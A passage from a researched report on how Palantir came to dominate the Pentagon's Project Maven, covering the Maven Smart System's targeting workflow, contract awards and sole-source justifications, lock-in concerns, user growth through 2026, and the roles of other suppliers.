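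According to Kraus, Palantir had been working on a display for Maven since 2018, so its work overlapped with Google's. Business Insider's source may have been describing that display loosely, or Palantir may have also done some algorithm work. The subaward records fit display work better than algorithm work, since they show that ECS paid Palantir for software licences.

### The prototypes

Maven's first users had trouble acting on what the algorithms found. According to Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir*, the models could detect cars and people, but military units were making decisions with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper and chat, which could not accommodate the AI. "The real issue is workflow," said Cameron Stanley, a former head of Maven who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He was speaking at a Palantir conference, and his explanation reflects well on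 the company. Manson found that more than half of the early detections were wrong, which suggests that the models were also part of the problem.

Cukor's answer was the display that Palantir, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and others were prototyping. Palantir's version gradually won out and became the Maven Smart System. It is unclear how Maven's team compared the prototypes, or how close the others came. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

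### Why the platform is harder to replace than an algorithm

The Maven Smart System is the screen on which military staff look at intelligence and decide what to do about it. CSIS describes how it handles a target:

1. Detection models, which can come from other suppliers, find possible targets in live drone or satellite video. The system draws a yellow box around each one.
2. The detections appear on a map together with data from other sensors and the positions of friendly forces.
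3. A user selects a target, and the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing them by time, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Stanley said that staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand.

Google's algorithms were part of the first step. A detection algorithm takes in video and returns labels, so a customer can swap one for another without changing much else. Maven's team did roughly that after Google left.

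Replacing the platform would be a much bigger job. Its users would have to learn a new system, and everyone who supplies it with models or data would have to connect them again. In 2024, the system at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Many military sensors use their own data formats, so connecting one can be a small engineering project. Each new connection makes the platform more useful and harder to replace.

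The government also has no rights to the code that Palantir wrote under the contract to develop the system, according to Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023). It does own the data it puts into the system, and it kept broad rights to use government-supplied models that Palantir modified. The Pentagon could therefore take its data and those models to another company, but that company would have to build its own platform.

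### The contracts

While Palantir was a subcontractor of ECS Federal, it received less than Microsoft or Clarifai. It became dominant in September 2020, when it won its own contract worth up to $91.2 million, almost three times Microsoft's recorded total.

| Date | What the contract covered | Amount | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | Software licences, under ECS Federal | $24.2 million | Unclear |
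| September 2020 | Research and development of the Maven Smart System | $91.2 million | Classed as competitive |
| May 2023 | Licences and support staff for five months | $13 million | None |
| May 2024 | The Maven Smart System for five years | $480 million | One bid sought, one received |
| September 2024 | More licences, support and hardware | $99.8 million | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Increase to the May 2024 contract | $795 million | None |

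The larger sums are ceilings on what the government can spend. The table may also be incomplete. The Army's account of the system's contract history omits a related AI contract, found by Poulson, under which the Pentagon had paid Palantir $56.1 million by May 2023.

The Army labeled the 2020 contract competitive because Palantir had answered a broad agency announcement, a standing call for research proposals. Agencies can judge such proposals without comparing them with one another, so the label does not show that Palantir beat a rival bid. According to Poulson, the contract ended in November 2022.

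The May 2023 award was a sole-source purchase, meaning the Army bought from one supplier without competition. Poulson put its value at $13 million, a figure the Army blacked out in its published justification. Officials wrote that they had met vendors weekly since September 2021 and had searched a Pentagon online marketplace for AI products. They concluded that the competing systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations" and that building a new system would mean "several years of delays". One alternative had looked promising, but the Army redacted its name and most of the reasons for rejecting it, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

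A year later the sums became much larger. Reuters' *Palantir wins $480 million US Army deal for 'Maven' prototype* (2024) reported a $480 million contract running to May 2029. The first order was for $153 million, according to a Palantir announcement relayed in Chowdhry's *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (2024). In September 2024 Palantir received a separate $100 million licence contract, which GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024) linked to plans for all the armed services to work together on the system.

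In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the $480 million contract to $1.275 billion. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported that it expected much more demand from the military. HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, a contract record last updated in September 2025, shows that the government had committed about $293 million, or 23 per cent of the new ceiling.

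### Maven's status in late 2026

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. One analyst called it "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the change only as something Feinberg had ordered. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

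Feinberg also changed how the military buys Maven. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that all Maven contracts are to move into an existing Army agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in July 2025 to merge 75 contracts into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). Most of those 75 contracts may be unrelated to Maven, so the $10 billion is not a measure of Maven spending. Combining the contracts may also make Maven spending harder to identify.

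The Pentagon's 2027 budget request is also hard to interpret. It includes a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, another system for managing battles, and CSIS does not give a separate figure for each.

The number of users is a better guide to Palantir's position. It rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the latest increase to the war with Iran. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, already had the system by March. NATO also acquired a version in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed a contract in November 2026.

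### Was it the product, the colonel or the lack of competition?

Cukor knew Palantir long before Maven. In 2011 he helped bring its software to American forces in Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users in eight weeks. The software combined records that units had kept separately, and once showed that American forces had raided the same place at least 20 times. This experience probably helps explain why Cukor turned to Palantir in 2018. His choice could have been favouritism, but he also had good evidence that the software worked in a war. His influence is a weaker explanation for the later contracts, because he left Maven in late 2021, before any of the sole-source awards.

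The system's performance better explains those later awards. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets and passed their approximate locations to the Ukrainians. The corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on one day. Kraus calls this Maven's breakthrough, and the system then spread through the American military.

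In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Palantir's system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment CSIS quotes. Palantir does not deserve all the credit, because computing had advanced for two decades and the targeting cell in the exercises could use other companies' detection models. An exercise is also easier than a war. More importantly for the choice of supplier, the assessment compared Palantir's system with an older way of working, not with a rival platform.

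The lack of competition resulted partly from the 2020 contract. The Army needed licences for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir had built on its own proprietary software, so only Palantir could sell them. This reasoning is somewhat circular, though the Army did look for other systems that could do the same job. By then a rival would have had to match years of field trials and data connections that the Pentagon had paid Palantir for.

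In the 2023 justification, the Army promised to survey the market again before buying more. It may have done so, but in May 2024 it still asked for only one bid. The contract record describes that award as a follow-on to a successful prototype. This way of buying is not limited to Maven. In August 2026, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on a memo telling agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, without the justifications that sole-source purchases require.

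The most likely explanation is that Palantir got its chance through Cukor and built a display that soldiers wanted to use. Demand then grew while the terms of the 2020 contract made it difficult for anyone else to compete. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University who studies military AI, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing "because people like it". Maven could be growing for that reason even if the Pentagon is locked in. A former senior defence official was more worried about the system becoming the military's main platform for command and control, which the official told DefenseScoop "would lock them in for a decade".

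### What other companies still do

Palantir dominates the supply of Maven's software platform, but the programme extends beyond that platform. In 2022 the Pentagon began splitting Maven between two organisations. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the JAIC, paid for Palantir's licences and managed the system's text features. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took the imagery work, including producing detection models. Feinberg's memo moves the remaining oversight of the Maven Smart System to the CDAO. Manson told DefenseScoop that the memo, as written, should not change NGA's own Maven programme, but that she intended to check.

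ECS Federal, now Everforth ECS, works on NGA's side of Maven. It describes itself as "a lead Maven prime contractor since 2017", with the job of bringing in other companies and fitting their AI into the programme. It had the same role when it hired Google, and that role is quite different from Palantir's. The company claims to have delivered more than 1,500 models, some government-owned and some commercial, but does not say how many are in use.

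ECS also has a small display product, the Joint Warfighter Toolbox. According to ECS's *The NGA Maven Program*, this web program takes in data, runs detection models on it and exports the results to whatever software a unit already uses. ECS built it for places where commercial tools might not be practical. The government owns the toolbox, so units have at least one way to use Maven's models without Palantir, though probably with far fewer features.

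Palantir depends on outside suppliers. In 2024 the Pentagon gave it a $33 million prototype agreement to bring other vendors' products into a data environment that the government owns. The agreement leaves room for other companies, but they have to work through this environment, which Palantir operates.

The language models that answer users' questions and summarise documents in the Maven Smart System also come from outside suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its vendors to remove the models of Anthropic, which had filled this role, but a federal judge blocked the designation behind the order in August, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026). In spring 2026 the Pentagon had been considering OpenAI, xAI and Google as possible replacements, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.
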